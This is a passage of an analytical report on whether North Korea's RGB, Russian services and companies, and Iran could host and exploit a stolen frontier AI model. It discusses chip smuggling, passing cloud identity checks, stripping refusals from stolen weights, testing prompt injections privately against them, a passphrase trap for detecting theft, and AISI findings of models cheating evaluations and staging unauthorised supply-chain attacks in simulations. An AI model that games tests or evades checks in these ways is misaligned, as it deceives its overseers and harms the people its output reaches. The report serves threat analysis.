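No independent confirmation has appeared in public. SC Media's *North Korea launches hacking hub focused on artificial intelligence* says the centre allegedly operates around the clock, but its source, Daily NK, had reported only a plan to do so, while the RGB was still choosing staff. Almost a year later, 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) placed the centre near the universities that train hackers and AI specialists, citing only unspecified "reporting". Daily NK's source also put the RGB under the army's General Staff, whereas Collins says it answers to Kim. The source may just have been describing the formal hierarchy.

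The centre that Daily NK describes probably exists in some form, since an agency that earns so much from hacking has a strong reason to study AI. But the report is weak evidence that the RGB could host a frontier model. The recruits had studied programming, automation or information security, and Daily NK gives no information about the centre's computers.

### What Kimsuky put on its servers

Kimsuky's own machines provide better evidence. In August 2026 Genians, a South Korean security company, published an analysis of logs from servers that the group used to control its malware. The hackers had installed three free programs for running language models: GPT4All, Msty and Ollama. Ollama, which Dougan's fake-news network in Moscow also used, creates a pair of key files when first started. These files were present, so the hackers had at least launched it. They had also set up GPT4All to search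 a collection of documents and base its answers on them. This would let them ask questions about stolen files without sending anything to a foreign AI company.

The servers also held a free program for recognizing speech and software for adding language models to the hackers' own tools, including components that let a model use Nvidia chips. Genians found no large training datasets or newly trained models.

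Hosting a frontier model would take far more than this. The three programs are designed mainly for one computer, and Genians lists no software like vLLM or SGLang, which spread a large model across many chips. Genians also doesn't name the models the hackers chose or show that the server had a GPU. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters takes up only 4 GB and can run slowly on an ordinary processor.

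The hackers also seem to have been beginners. They had saved Korean-language web guides to machine learning, including one on using a language model in C#, the programming language they worked in. They still asked ChatGPT questions, first translating them into English with Google Translate. One question was how to turn off a feature of Microsoft's antivirus software. If Research Center 227 was supplying the RGB's hackers with AI tools by then, these hackers had not benefited much.

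### The universities and what they study

The RGB could also recruit civilian researchers. Hyuk Kim's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (38 North, 2024) traces the country's work on AI to the 1990s. In 2013 the government set up an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which now belongs to the Ministry of Information Industry. Kim Il Sung University opened a centre in 2014 that works on speech recognition, text recognition and translation, and many other universities have started AI courses since 2018. Kim Chaek University of Technology, the other leading source of technical talent, trains hackers and IT workers as well as AI researchers.

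Few of these researchers publish abroad. In 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), Hyuk Kim searched an international database for about 800 technical terms and found 161 North Korean papers from 2017 to 2023 that might involve AI. That ranked the country 145th out of 160. China had about 860,000 papers. The count includes some papers that only use common statistical methods, but it leaves out North Korea's own journals, where some of the country's most relevant work appears.

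The topics are mostly practical, and the models are small. One team used a neural network to control the motors in industrial robots. Another improved software for reading printed Chinese characters. A 2022 paper in a North Korean journal described a wargame in which a program learned by trial and error, earning rewards for winning, surviving, and landing a high share of its artillery shells on the enemy. The paper's lead author may also have written a 2023 paper on transfer learning, or adapting a trained model to a new task. A host might want to adapt stolen weights this way, but the 2023 paper dealt with a very simple kind of network.

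A 2020 paper on reading car number plates gives a better idea of what North Korean engineers do well. According to Daily NK, the engineers said they had redesigned their software to run on ordinary processors because too few of the country's computers had GPUs. The new version took 70 milliseconds to read a plate instead of 300, and its accuracy fell only from 96.8 to 96.1 per cent. A host short of chips would have to make the same kind of trade-off when compressing a stolen model. The engineers would still have to learn how large language models work, but free tools and guides are available.

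About 70 of the papers Hyuk Kim counted had co-authors at Chinese institutions, even though a 2016 UN resolution restricts scientific cooperation with North Korea. Many of these co-authors worked at universities in north-eastern China, near the border, and at least one North Korean author had earned a doctorate there. Visiting researchers have probably used better computers in China than they had at home.

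There is less evidence of work on language models. *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (Jung, 2025) reports that a February 2025 state video showed members of Kim Il Sung University's AI institute using a program called "GPT-4 Real Case: Writing". NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* quotes a South Korean intelligence official who spoke in 2024 of signs that the North was trying to develop its own generative AI. North Korea has not published anything like Russia's GigaChat, so outsiders cannot judge how far any such effort has got.

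The most useful engineers may be the IT workers who take foreign jobs under false identities. 38 North describes one who used a language model to answer questions during an interview with an AI company and heard the same day from about 20 other companies with AI jobs to fill. The case comes from an investigator's unpublished notes. Someone who spent a year in such a job could learn to serve a large model on modern chips, which is hard to practise in Pyongyang. Most IT workers answer to the Munitions Industry Department, so the RGB might have to ask for them, but Kim could order the department to provide them.

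### The chips on record

*Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026*, from the American think tank ISW, reports that South Korea's state-run Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS) has identified three chips that North Korea uses for AI and military work: Nvidia's Tesla P100 and GeForce RTX 2070, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, a phone chip. Daily NK reports that laboratories at Kim Il Sung University were using Nvidia's GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, around the time of the number-plate paper.

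The next table compares the three Nvidia chips with an H200, which nobody has documented in North Korea. The fourth column uses the same assumptions as the table for Iran. The last column counts only the chips needed to hold the compressed weights of the assumed frontier model.

| Chip | Released | Memory | Largest model on one chip | Chips for the frontier model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
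| GTX 980 | 2014 | 4 GB | 6 billion parameters | 375 |
| Tesla P100 | 2016 | 16 GB | 22 billion | 94 |
| RTX 2070 | 2018 | 8 GB | 11 billion | 188 |
| H200 | 2024 | 141 GB | 200 billion | 11 |

Even if North Korea had 94 P100s in one place, they would run a frontier model very slowly, and Nvidia's newest software no longer supports them. ISW calls the smuggled graphics cards "advanced", which overstates their capability by 2026 standards. Patrick, in *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, reports INSS's concern that facial recognition and voice synthesis could help the country's thieves. Old gaming cards can run both, so INSS may be right about the threat even if North Korea has no hardware suitable for a frontier model.

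The list probably misses the best machines, because researchers can mention an old card in a paper without giving away a secret, while the RGB has no reason to disclose a new server. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* cites a source in China who said that North Korean trading companies were bringing in top-end GPUs. Daily NK reports that powerful agencies overseeing hacking teams or military research had ordered them despite prices of tens of thousands of dollars each. Gaming cards cost far less, so these would have been data-centre accelerators. The claims rest on another single anonymous source, who gave neither the models nor the quantity.

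### Three servers for half a day's theft

The RGB could afford a small installation. North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, or roughly $5.5 million a day, according to a multinational sanctions-monitoring team cited by ISW. If North Korea paid the same inflated price as Iran, about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, three servers would cost $2.7 million, about half of what the hackers stole in an average day.

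The third server would be well worth buying. Two servers would leave room for only eleven long conversations, as in Iran, while three would leave room for about 124 by the same calculation. That would be plenty for a team of fifty analysts, or for several hacking groups with a few agents each.

To buy servers with stolen cryptocurrency, the RGB would have to launder it and find a seller who will take the proceeds. It has experience of both. Kimsuky has bought hardware and rented servers with PayPal, American Express cards and Bitcoin, according to Barnhart and colleagues. Daily NK reports that bodies under the RGB buy electronic parts through Chinese trading companies, which disguise the deals as private business.

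Suppliers are close by, in China. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found in September that restricted Nvidia AI chips were still reaching China despite years of export controls. Someone would then have to smuggle them into North Korea, and Daily NK's source described such a route across the border from Liaoning and Jilin provinces. Three servers weigh perhaps 400 kilograms, a modest load for smugglers who already carry computers. If Nvidia chips became too hard to find, Chinese accelerators might be good enough.

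North Korea is short of electricity, but it could still run three servers, which would draw about 30 kW plus cooling. KDI (2026), a South Korean state research institute, studied satellite images of the main hydroelectric plants and found limits on how they operate. ISW adds that the country may be mining less coal than it needs while exporting more. The RGB would still get power before almost anyone else in Pyongyang. Repairs would be a bigger problem, because each replacement chip would have to be smuggled in by the same route as the first ones.

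### Running the model in China or on rented machines

The RGB could avoid most of these problems by leaving the model outside North Korea. Its analysts would then need only a slow internet connection, since 100,000 tokens of text is about half a megabyte. Kimsuky may already work this way on a small scale. Genians doesn't give the location of the machine with the language models, but one of the control servers in the campaign had an address in South Korea.

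Renting would also be cheaper. At an assumed $3 an hour for each H200, renting 24 would cost about $630,000 a year, less than a quarter of the smuggled price of three servers. Hyuk Kim warned in January 2024 that cloud companies offered customers remote access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, while sanctions and export controls mainly covered physical goods.

Cloud companies normally check who their customers are, but North Koreans have a lot of practice at passing such checks. According to 38 North, their IT workers learned to get past the live photo tests that online platforms use, and began using more faked faces and voices in late 2025. Kimsuky has also used stolen cryptocurrency to rent computing power and mine clean coins. The mining machines would probably be useless for a language model, but renting accelerators under a false name would take much the same steps.

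Once the account was open, the cloud company might not notice anything odd, because a customer who uploads a few thousand gigabytes and keeps 24 accelerators busy looks like any small AI business. The model's developer could give cloud companies a digital fingerprint of the stolen file, but compressing the weights would change the fingerprint. Investigators would more likely find the account by tracing a payment or an attack back to it.

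If the RGB rented servers, it would face the same risks as a Russian service that did so. The provider could close its account, and the disks could be seized with the weights, the hackers' instructions and stolen documents on them. Encryption would help protect the stored files, and recent Nvidia chips can also protect data in their memory, but neither would stop the provider from closing the account, so a careful RGB would keep a second copy of the weights in North Korea.

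A North Korean team could run its own servers in a rented office in China instead of using a cloud company. Grey Dynamics' *North Korean Intel Reorg* describes long-standing links between the two countries that give North Korean cyber units bases, components and internet routes in China. Electricity would be reliable and spare parts easy to find. Relations have also improved, and President Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026.

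But the Chinese security services could enter the office at any time, and a stolen American frontier model would give them a strong reason to. They might copy it, demand a share of its use or shut it down to avoid a quarrel with Washington. China and North Korea don't fully trust each other. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *North Korea steps up on several fronts* reports that North Korean diplomats collect intelligence on both China and Russia.

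Russia is another possible location. A June 2024 agreement between Russia and North Korea covers cooperation on AI, according to NK Insider, and Daily NK's source said the RGB has a department for dealing with Russian experts. But Russia is short of modern accelerators, and its agencies would probably want to keep a copy of any model hosted there.

A team abroad can also lose touch with its government. When North Korea and its neighbours closed their borders in 2020, some hackers outside the country appear to have lost the regime's support. Barnhart and colleagues saw more groups paying for their own operations with ransomware and theft. A similar closure could leave a stolen model with a few people who needed to raise their own money.

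### What the RGB could do first

The RGB could almost certainly run an open-weight model of up to about 20 billion parameters inside North Korea now, since one P100 can hold it. With four smuggled H200s, it could run a much larger model. The compressed weights of a model the size of Sber's GigaChat 4 take up 354 GB, which would leave enough memory for about five long conversations. The chips would fit in one server and the model would come with instructions, so even Kimsuky's beginners could probably get it working within a few months.

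The RGB could possibly run a frontier model on three servers in Pyongyang, but the evidence for this is its money and smuggling skills, not any known installation. The weakest part of the case is whether it has the engineers. A dozen people with experience at foreign AI companies might be enough, but nobody outside North Korea knows whether the RGB could assemble them.

If the RGB stole a model now, it would probably start with rented machines or an office in China, because it could have either within weeks. It could move the model to North Korea once the servers arrived there. A compressed copy of the assumed frontier model would fit on a single 2,000 GB disk, so a courier could take it across the border long before Pyongyang had the hardware to run it.

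## What would each host want the model for, and would a free one do?

A free open-weight model would be good enough for most of what these hosts already do with AI. A stolen frontier model would help most with breaking into well-defended networks, so the SVR has the strongest reason to want one, followed by the RGB and the GRU's hackers. Free models could do nearly everything Iran's Revolutionary Guards now use AI for. Sber might quietly use a stolen model to improve GigaChat, but it would gain little by selling access, and Yandex would gain even less.

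Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can monitor how people use their models. The companies know only about the users they catch and can't see anyone running a free model on a private machine, so their cases probably overstate how much these services depend on American models.

### Hacking and intelligence analysis

All four intelligence organisations hack foreign networks, and the suspected SVR operation that used Claude shows how useful a strong model is to a skilled team. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operators who used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that offered malware. They could pick out Ukrainian officials and drone makers by matching hotel records with data from guests' devices.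 They also linked victims' WhatsApp accounts to their own browsers, turned off read receipts and copied conversations in bulk.

None of this required a new kind of attack. Anthropic found that AI mainly reduced the labour, and that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. A service with a fixed number of officers can therefore attack more organisations at once. The hackers in these cases did not use Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which suggests that free models could soon support similar campaigns, if they can't already.

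Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) finds that from January to June, Iran's hackers used the same deceptive emails, stolen passwords and data-wiping malware as before, but AI helped them prepare attacks faster. The security company CloudSEK estimated that an attacker would now need less than five minutes to get a list of reachable American industrial controllers with known default passwords. APT42, a group that Western researchers link to the IRGC, gave Google's Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona the target would be likely to answer.

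Some Iranian operators haven't made good use of the models they already have. One group left emojis in its malware's debugging messages, probably because nobody cleaned up code that a model had written. HarfangLab, a French security company, studied another campaign and concluded that AI had not made up for hasty work and a lack of technical understanding. A better model would write better code for these operators, but it would not choose sensible targets or keep them from giving themselves away.

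North Korean hackers use AI for similar preparation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that the government-backed group UNC2970 used Gemini to gather public information and profile valuable targets. A free model is enough for Kimsuky's private document search, and a stolen one would be better only if the documents were hard to interpret.

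### Weapons and command systems

The Jamestown Foundation reports that Russia finalised its armaments programme for 2027–2036 in late December 2025 and plans to use AI in strategic nuclear forces, air defence, space systems, electronic warfare, communications, command systems and robots. Most of these need small, fast models that do one job predictably. Command systems are the most likely place for a large language model, which could summarise reports from hundreds of units or draft plans for a headquarters.

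A stolen model would fit badly into a ten-year programme, because it would soon be out of date and the Defence Ministry could not count on getting the next version. Software the model wrote would stay useful much longer, so a weapons laboratory would probably want the weights for engineering work.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Claude helped with the coordination, navigation and targeting code, while a small language model on each drone would choose whether to attack, observe or return. The team claimed to have money from the Defence Ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this.

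A consultant in Mali divided the work in much the same way. According to Anthropic, the consultant used Claude to design a phone-interception system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account. In both cases the strongest model helped during development, and a much smaller one was enough afterwards. A GRU laboratory could also do much of that development with free models, though the stronger model might save it months on long, difficult projects.

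Iran's commanders advertised AI in missiles, drones and boats before the war, but Recorded Future found no independent confirmation that Iran used any of it in combat. Iran's biggest military effects came from massed missiles and drones, and from mines and small boats in the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian user did use Claude to compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces from public photographs, transponder signals and satellite images. A free model can handle this kind of collecting and sorting.

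### Propaganda

The SVR has a motive to use a model for influence operations as well as espionage. Anthropic removed the account of a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who produced daily material for a local radio station. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, an influence operation that the Wagner mercenary group once ran and that reportedly came under SVR control in late 2023. Claude turned the user's pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts. It also wrote staff contracts that required loyalty to Russia and recommended which employees to dismiss.

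Claude refused when a user asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The user switched to anonymous sources and continued. An open-weight model with its refusals removed would have been more likely to comply, which is presumably why the GRU-funded server in Moscow ran one.

Iran has benefited more from AI in propaganda than in any other field, according to Recorded Future. The group Explosive Media makes animated videos mocking President Trump with Lego figures. It can finish a two-minute video in about a day, and its representative told the BBC that the Iranian regime was a customer. Another campaign used 47 fake accounts to spread AI videos of American military funerals and distressed soldiers. The videos drew more than 40 million views, and hundreds of them probably came from two or three prompts.

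Image and video generators make this material, so a stolen language model would add little to it. Better text would also not solve the propagandists' main problem, which is reaching people. Anthropic found that most of the influence campaigns it disrupted reached few real people, and that the widest audiences came through state radio and television. A stronger model might help more in private conversations, where a fake persona has to stay convincing for weeks, but the Russian and Iranian cases mostly involved mass-producing content.

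### Watching people at home

Iranian security bodies already use language models to monitor Iranians. Anthropic banned 16 accounts that it linked with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security organisations. One organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition accounts, and to build a web interface for a central database of people under surveillance. A unit in Qom used Claude to build a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool and collected people's identities from social networks.

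A free model could have processed the tweets quickly. At about 50 tokens each, they total about 7.8 million tokens, which a small model on one graphics card would read in just over an hour if it handled 2,000 tokens a second. Building the software was harder. Claude's safeguards blocked explicit requests for profiling but allowed many requests for the tools.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI made state surveillance cheaper without really changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). The IRGC's other surveillance methods don't depend on language models. Recorded Future cites an investigation that found Iran has used FindFace, a Russian facial-recognition system, since 2019.

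In Russia, the FSB is the main institution that would want a stolen model for domestic surveillance. The GRU and the SVR spy mostly on foreigners, and Sber and Yandex would have little reason of their own to use one this way.

### Could Sber sell it?

Banerjee thinks a thief could undercut the original developer only with a model that is very good for its price and that customers can't yet buy elsewhere. Even then, he expects the developer to win the customers back by releasing its best model.

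The argument is a little weaker for Russia than for the rest of the world. Anthropic does not offer Claude there and Russian users have to disguise their location, so Sber would not have to match American prices at home. But it would still have to compete with free models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which Yandex already rents out. A stolen model would need to be clearly better than those, and Sber would have to run it at a scale that took chips away from GigaChat.

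Selling access would also expose the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in an unusual way to a secret passphrase, then type the phrase into any service it suspected. Sber could retrain the model to remove such responses, but it could never be sure it had found them all.

### Using it to train GigaChat

Sber could instead distil the stolen model into GigaChat, so that customers never used the original. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Those companies had to work through accounts that Anthropic could close, whereas a host with the weights could query the model as often as its chips allowed. It could also record the probability that the model gave to every possible next token, which can teach a student model more than the chosen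 words alone.

A small installation could do this work. Suppose Sber wanted a million worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each, or ten billion tokens. Five servers with 141 GB chips, each producing the 5,000 tokens a second assumed earlier, would generate them in about five days. The same servers would need 25 years to generate all 20 trillion tokens of GigaChat 4's planned training text. The stolen model would therefore be useful mainly in the last stages of training, when a fairly small set of good examples can make a large difference.

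The theft would be much harder to detect than if the stolen model were offered as a public service. GigaChat might reproduce some of the teacher model's phrases and mistakes, but the teacher model's developer would probably suspect distillation through false accounts, which is common, before it suspected theft.

However, Sber can already train GigaChat on the answers of better models that are free. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, is well ahead of GigaChat 4 on long software tasks. Until Sber has learned what it can from these free models, a stolen one would add only a modest gain. There is no public evidence that Sber has trained GigaChat on any stolen model's answers.

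### Does the export drive change the sum?

Sber wants to sell AI to governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya in June 2026 that a country's own model would at first be "slower and not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek", but would match that country's values (*Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*). He also argued that customers needed smaller, cheaper models for specific jobs. Sber's sales pitch therefore doesn't depend on having the most capable model.

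Russia's new AI law would make a stolen model awkward to sell under its own name. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* describes two official categories. A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life, and the developer must be able to reproduce it fully. A "national" model may include foreign parts if they come under open licences. A stolen model would fit neither category, because Sber could not reproduce its training and would have no licence for it. The Kremlin could ignore its own rules, but a foreign government might ask for the paperwork. A customer that received a copy to run in its own country could also let American investigators examine it.

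Exports therefore make Sber less likely to serve the stolen model directly but somewhat more likely to use it to train GigaChat, because a better GigaChat would have more buyers. Yandex has even less reason to use a stolen model, because it already builds on free Chinese weights and has more to lose abroad.

### How the RGB could make money from it

The RGB would have to compare any income from a stolen model with the roughly $2 billion in cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers stole in 2025. If it rented out three servers with eight H200s each, and sold all 5,000 tokens a second that each server could produce at $10 per million, it would earn about $4.7 million a year, which is less than its hackers stole on an average day.

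Selling a copy of the weights would pay better. Banerjee suggests that another state might offer $100 million or more, though he doubts the weights would be worth that much when free models are only a few months behind. $100 million is about eighteen days of North Korean cryptocurrency theft. The RGB would also lose control of the weights, and the buyer could pass them on or be caught with them.

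The model could earn far more by helping the hackers steal. Cryptocurrency services often publish the code that controls their customers' money, so hackers who find a new flaw can steal money within minutes. If a stolen model increased the annual haul by 1 per cent, the extra $20 million would pay for the three servers seven times over. Free models can search the same code, but defenders can run them too and fix what they find, so the RGB would profit most from flaws that only a better model could detect.

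North Korea's remote IT workers are another source of income. Anthropic (2025) describes how some of them used Claude in their fraudulent employment. Public estimates of their earnings are uncertain, but 5,000 workers earning $60,000 each (both round guesses) would bring in $300 million a year, less than a sixth of the cryptocurrency haul. A worker needs a model that can answer an interviewer's questions and finish ordinary programming tasks, and free models can do both. Most of the money would also go to the Munitions Industry Department, so the RGB would have little reason to use scarce chips for these workers.

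### How far behind are free models?

Free models are behind the best closed ones, and further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. In October 2026 it put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. The leading free model for hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found that free models lag frontier models by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Published tests may overstate free models' abilities, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on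 tests with secret questions.

A thief would lose part of this lead while the host got the stolen model running. The table assumes that this takes three months, and that a free model needs almost no preparation because it comes with instructions. The last column assumes that the thief took the weights three months before the developer released the model.

| Measure | Lag of free models | Lead left: released model | Lead left: unreleased model |
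|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 4 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| Hacking | 6–7 months | 3–4 months | 6–7 months |
| Tests with secret questions | 8–10 months | 5–7 months | 8–10 months |

A host that stole a released model for office work could therefore spend three months installing it, after which it would be the best model the host could get for only one more month. These figures are averages, and a sudden advance at one company could make a particular model worth stealing for longer. A slow or unlucky engineering team could take so long to install the model that free ones would catch up first.

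Iran is unusual because it may not have the chips to run the largest free models well. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card matched the frontier within about a year. The IRGC is therefore further behind than these lags suggest. But a stolen model would not help until the IRGC had more hardware, and with that hardware it could also run the best free models.

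Free models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that one of them, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. A GRU or RGB team that could do the same would not need a stolen model to attack people in the short period before their browsers were updated.

### What only the newest models can do

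Developers now hold back some of their models' most dangerous abilities, even from paying customers. AISI reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. In September OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A hacker with an ordinary account would not get those abilities, but someone who stole the weights could try to unlock them by training the model to stop refusing.

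Cryptography gives the clearest recent example of what unreleased models can do. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies have withheld their methods and say the public faces no immediate threat. They are moving their own systems to newer, unaffected standards by the first half of 2027.

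Iran's hackers would get little from such a discovery in their usual work, because they get in with default passwords and deceptive emails and seldom need to break encryption. It could be more useful at home to the IRGC, which has interests in telecommunications and might be able to record Iranians' encrypted traffic. Russian intelligence has more obvious uses for it. If the flaws let someone read protected messages, a service could read traffic it had intercepted years ago, which the new standards would not protect. It is unclear from the statement whether the flaws would allow that.

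A stolen copy of the model would not automatically include the flaws already found, so the thief would have to find them again. Earlier work suggests that the thief might have enough computing power to do this. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and one researcher found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme not yet in use. This took 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage. At $10 per million tokens, $100,000 would buy ten billion tokens, which the five servers in the Sber example could produce in about five days. The thief would also need a cryptographer who could tell a real discovery from a plausible mistake. Russia has such people, and knowing that a weakness exists would help them.

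The weights would also help a spy service attack others who use the same model. Many organisations let AI agents read their email and documents, and an attacker can hide instructions in those texts. In one of Anthropic's cases, Russian-speaking criminals did this to an AI vendor's test system and obtained its access keys. An attacker with the weights could test hidden instructions in private and calculate which wording was most likely to work. A free model would be a poor substitute because instructions that work on one model often fail on another. The developer's separate filters might still catch the attack, and the advantage would shrink as customers moved to a newer version.

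The same criminals then tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. They failed, and Anthropic did not link them to a state, but their attempts show that some hackers already think an unreleased model is worth a lot of effort.

### Which hosts would notice the difference?

The SVR has the most to gain from using a stolen frontier model instead of a free one. It attacks governments and defence companies that fix known flaws quickly, and it has the skill to exploit new flaws that a better model finds. If the operators in Anthropic's case did work for the SVR, their choice of Claude over a free model is the best evidence that any of these hosts cares about the difference in ability. But they may have chosen Claude because they lacked a server good enough to run a free model.

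Whether a free model would do for the GRU depends on the unit. Unit 26165 and Sandworm could use an advanced model to find unknown flaws in email systems or power-grid controls. The propagandists the GRU pays can manage with an 8-billion-parameter model. An officer who arranges sabotage needs explosives and couriers more than better software.

The RGB's cryptocurrency thieves could make money from even a few months' lead over free models, so they have nearly as strong a motive as the SVR to steal a frontier model. Kimsuky's beginners would learn more from a free model with good instructions than from a stolen one. Since North Korea would probably have to rent or smuggle hardware to run either, the RGB could start with a free model and steal a better one once its engineers had enough experience.

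Of the intelligence organisations, the IRGC would notice the least difference between a stolen model and a free one. It might still want a stolen model for prestige, or in case it lost access to foreign services, but free weights already protect it against that loss. For now, it would benefit more from a few people who could make full use of the free weights.

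## Would these hosts keep a model's safeguards and test it for danger?

These hosts would probably do both only in part. Sber and Yandex would put filters around any stolen model that the public could use, mainly to keep it from offending the state or embarrassing the company. The GRU, the SVR, the RGB and the IRGC would want a model that does what their officers ask, so they would probably remove any refusals that got in the way. Every host would limit who could use the model, if only to hide the theft. The evidence is fairly good for the two companies, because researchers have tested their models, but weak for the Russian services and weaker still for Iran and North Korea.

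### What careful developers do in 2026

Leading American developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades control. They publish safety frameworks that set out what protections a model needs if tests show it is dangerous. When a model works as an agent, the developer also runs separate software that monitors its actions.

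Outsiders check some of this work. Researchers at AISI have attacked frontier companies' internal monitors to find their weak points. In September 2026 they reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people install. AISI also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so even a skilled tester can misjudge what a model can do.

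A thief would get only some of the developer's safeguards. The refusals trained into a model are part of its weights, so they would still work at first on the host's machine, but the host would have to build its own filters, monitors and account checks.

### What Sber and Yandex publish

Sber's model cards cover ability in detail but report no tests for danger. The GigaChat 3.5 Ultra card gives the finished model's scores on fifteen tests, including coding, maths and work as an agent. It reports no red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and no check on whether the model could help with an attack. Its "Alignment" section describes training that made the model follow instructions better and do better in side-by-side comparisons. The GigaChat 3.1 Ultra card is similar. Sber added training data on biology, chemistry and other hard subjects for that model, but the card reports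 no test of whether the data made the model more useful to someone building a weapon.

Sber pays some attention to harmful answers. *GigaChat Family* describes professional trainers who rated answers for safety as well as accuracy. On a test of harmlessness from *MERA* (2024), a collection of Russian-language evaluations, GigaChat 2 MAX scored 94.8 per cent, the same as human test-takers and just above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 93.1. In this test, the model must pick the better of two ready-made replies to a question. A model could choose well every time and still help with an attack if asked. The published scores are all multiples of one fifty-eighth, which suggests that the test has only 58 questions and that GigaChat beat Claude by one answer.

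The newer GigaChat 3.1 Ultra scored 0.871 on the full version of this test, which also covers honesty and helpfulness, and 0.879 on a hate speech test, according to the MERA leaderboard. Neither test measures a model's ability to hack.

*GigaChat Family* also mentions a "censorship filter" for inappropriate content, but the filter is in Sber's online service, so anyone who downloads the open weights gets the model without it. Sber also publishes base models, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Many open-weight developers do the same, and GigaChat is far enough behind the frontier that the danger is limited. But Sber has never handled a model whose abilities frightened its own engineers, so it may not treat a stolen frontier model the way it treats GigaChat.

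Sber is more careful about security. In April 2025 it published a list of 70 threats to AI systems, covering every stage from preparing data to running the finished product. *Russia's First Cyber Threat Model for AI Systems Presented by Sberbank* (www1.ru, 2025) describes the list as dealing with data privacy and integrity. The list would help Sber protect a stolen model from an attacker, but not determine whether the model could carry out an attack itself. The Bank of Russia, which regulates Sber, recommends in *AI security in finance* (2026) that a person confirm risky operations, such as payments, when a financial institution uses AI for them. A bank that follows this advice already has some practice in limiting what a model may do alone.

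Yandex's *AI / ML Security* offers rewards for flaws in its generative AI services, including ways to extract a model's weights or other users' conversations. The programme excludes unethical content and tricks that change only what the model writes for the person using them, so a researcher who got Yandex's assistant, Alice, to write malware would probably earn nothing. Yandex says it takes ethics seriously and asks users to report bad answers with the thumbs-down button or through customer support. This is a reasonable way to run a security programme, since other companies also handle security flaws and bad answers separately, but it gives outsiders little reason to look for dangerous abilities.

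Russia has ethical guidance for AI too. *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (Neznamov, 2024) covers 42 issues, including data privacy and who is responsible when AI causes harm. Such guidance could influence a public product, but a secret unit working for military intelligence could easily ignore it.

Russia also has researchers who could test a stolen model properly. Alekseevskaia, Khaibullin and Turdakov, at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Ivannikov Institute for System Programming and Moscow State University, use red-teaming to build models that resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. At least one Sber researcher has worked on automating jailbreaks. A host could bring in these researchers as easily as the engineers who set up the servers. Their skills would be equally useful for strengthening a stolen model's refusals and for defeating them.

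### A model can avoid politics and still help a criminal

Russian chatbots refuse many questions, but mostly political ones. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked in Russian and about people born in Russia. When asked about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to search results.

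*Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of model safety in Kazakhstan, allows a comparison between models' caution about politics and their caution about crime. The researchers put thousands of questions to twelve models and judged whether each answer was safe. The table shows the share of unsafe answers in Russian for four of the models. "Malicious uses" includes requests for help with crimes and disinformation, and "local topics" includes sensitive politics, history and ethnic relations in Kazakhstan and Russia.

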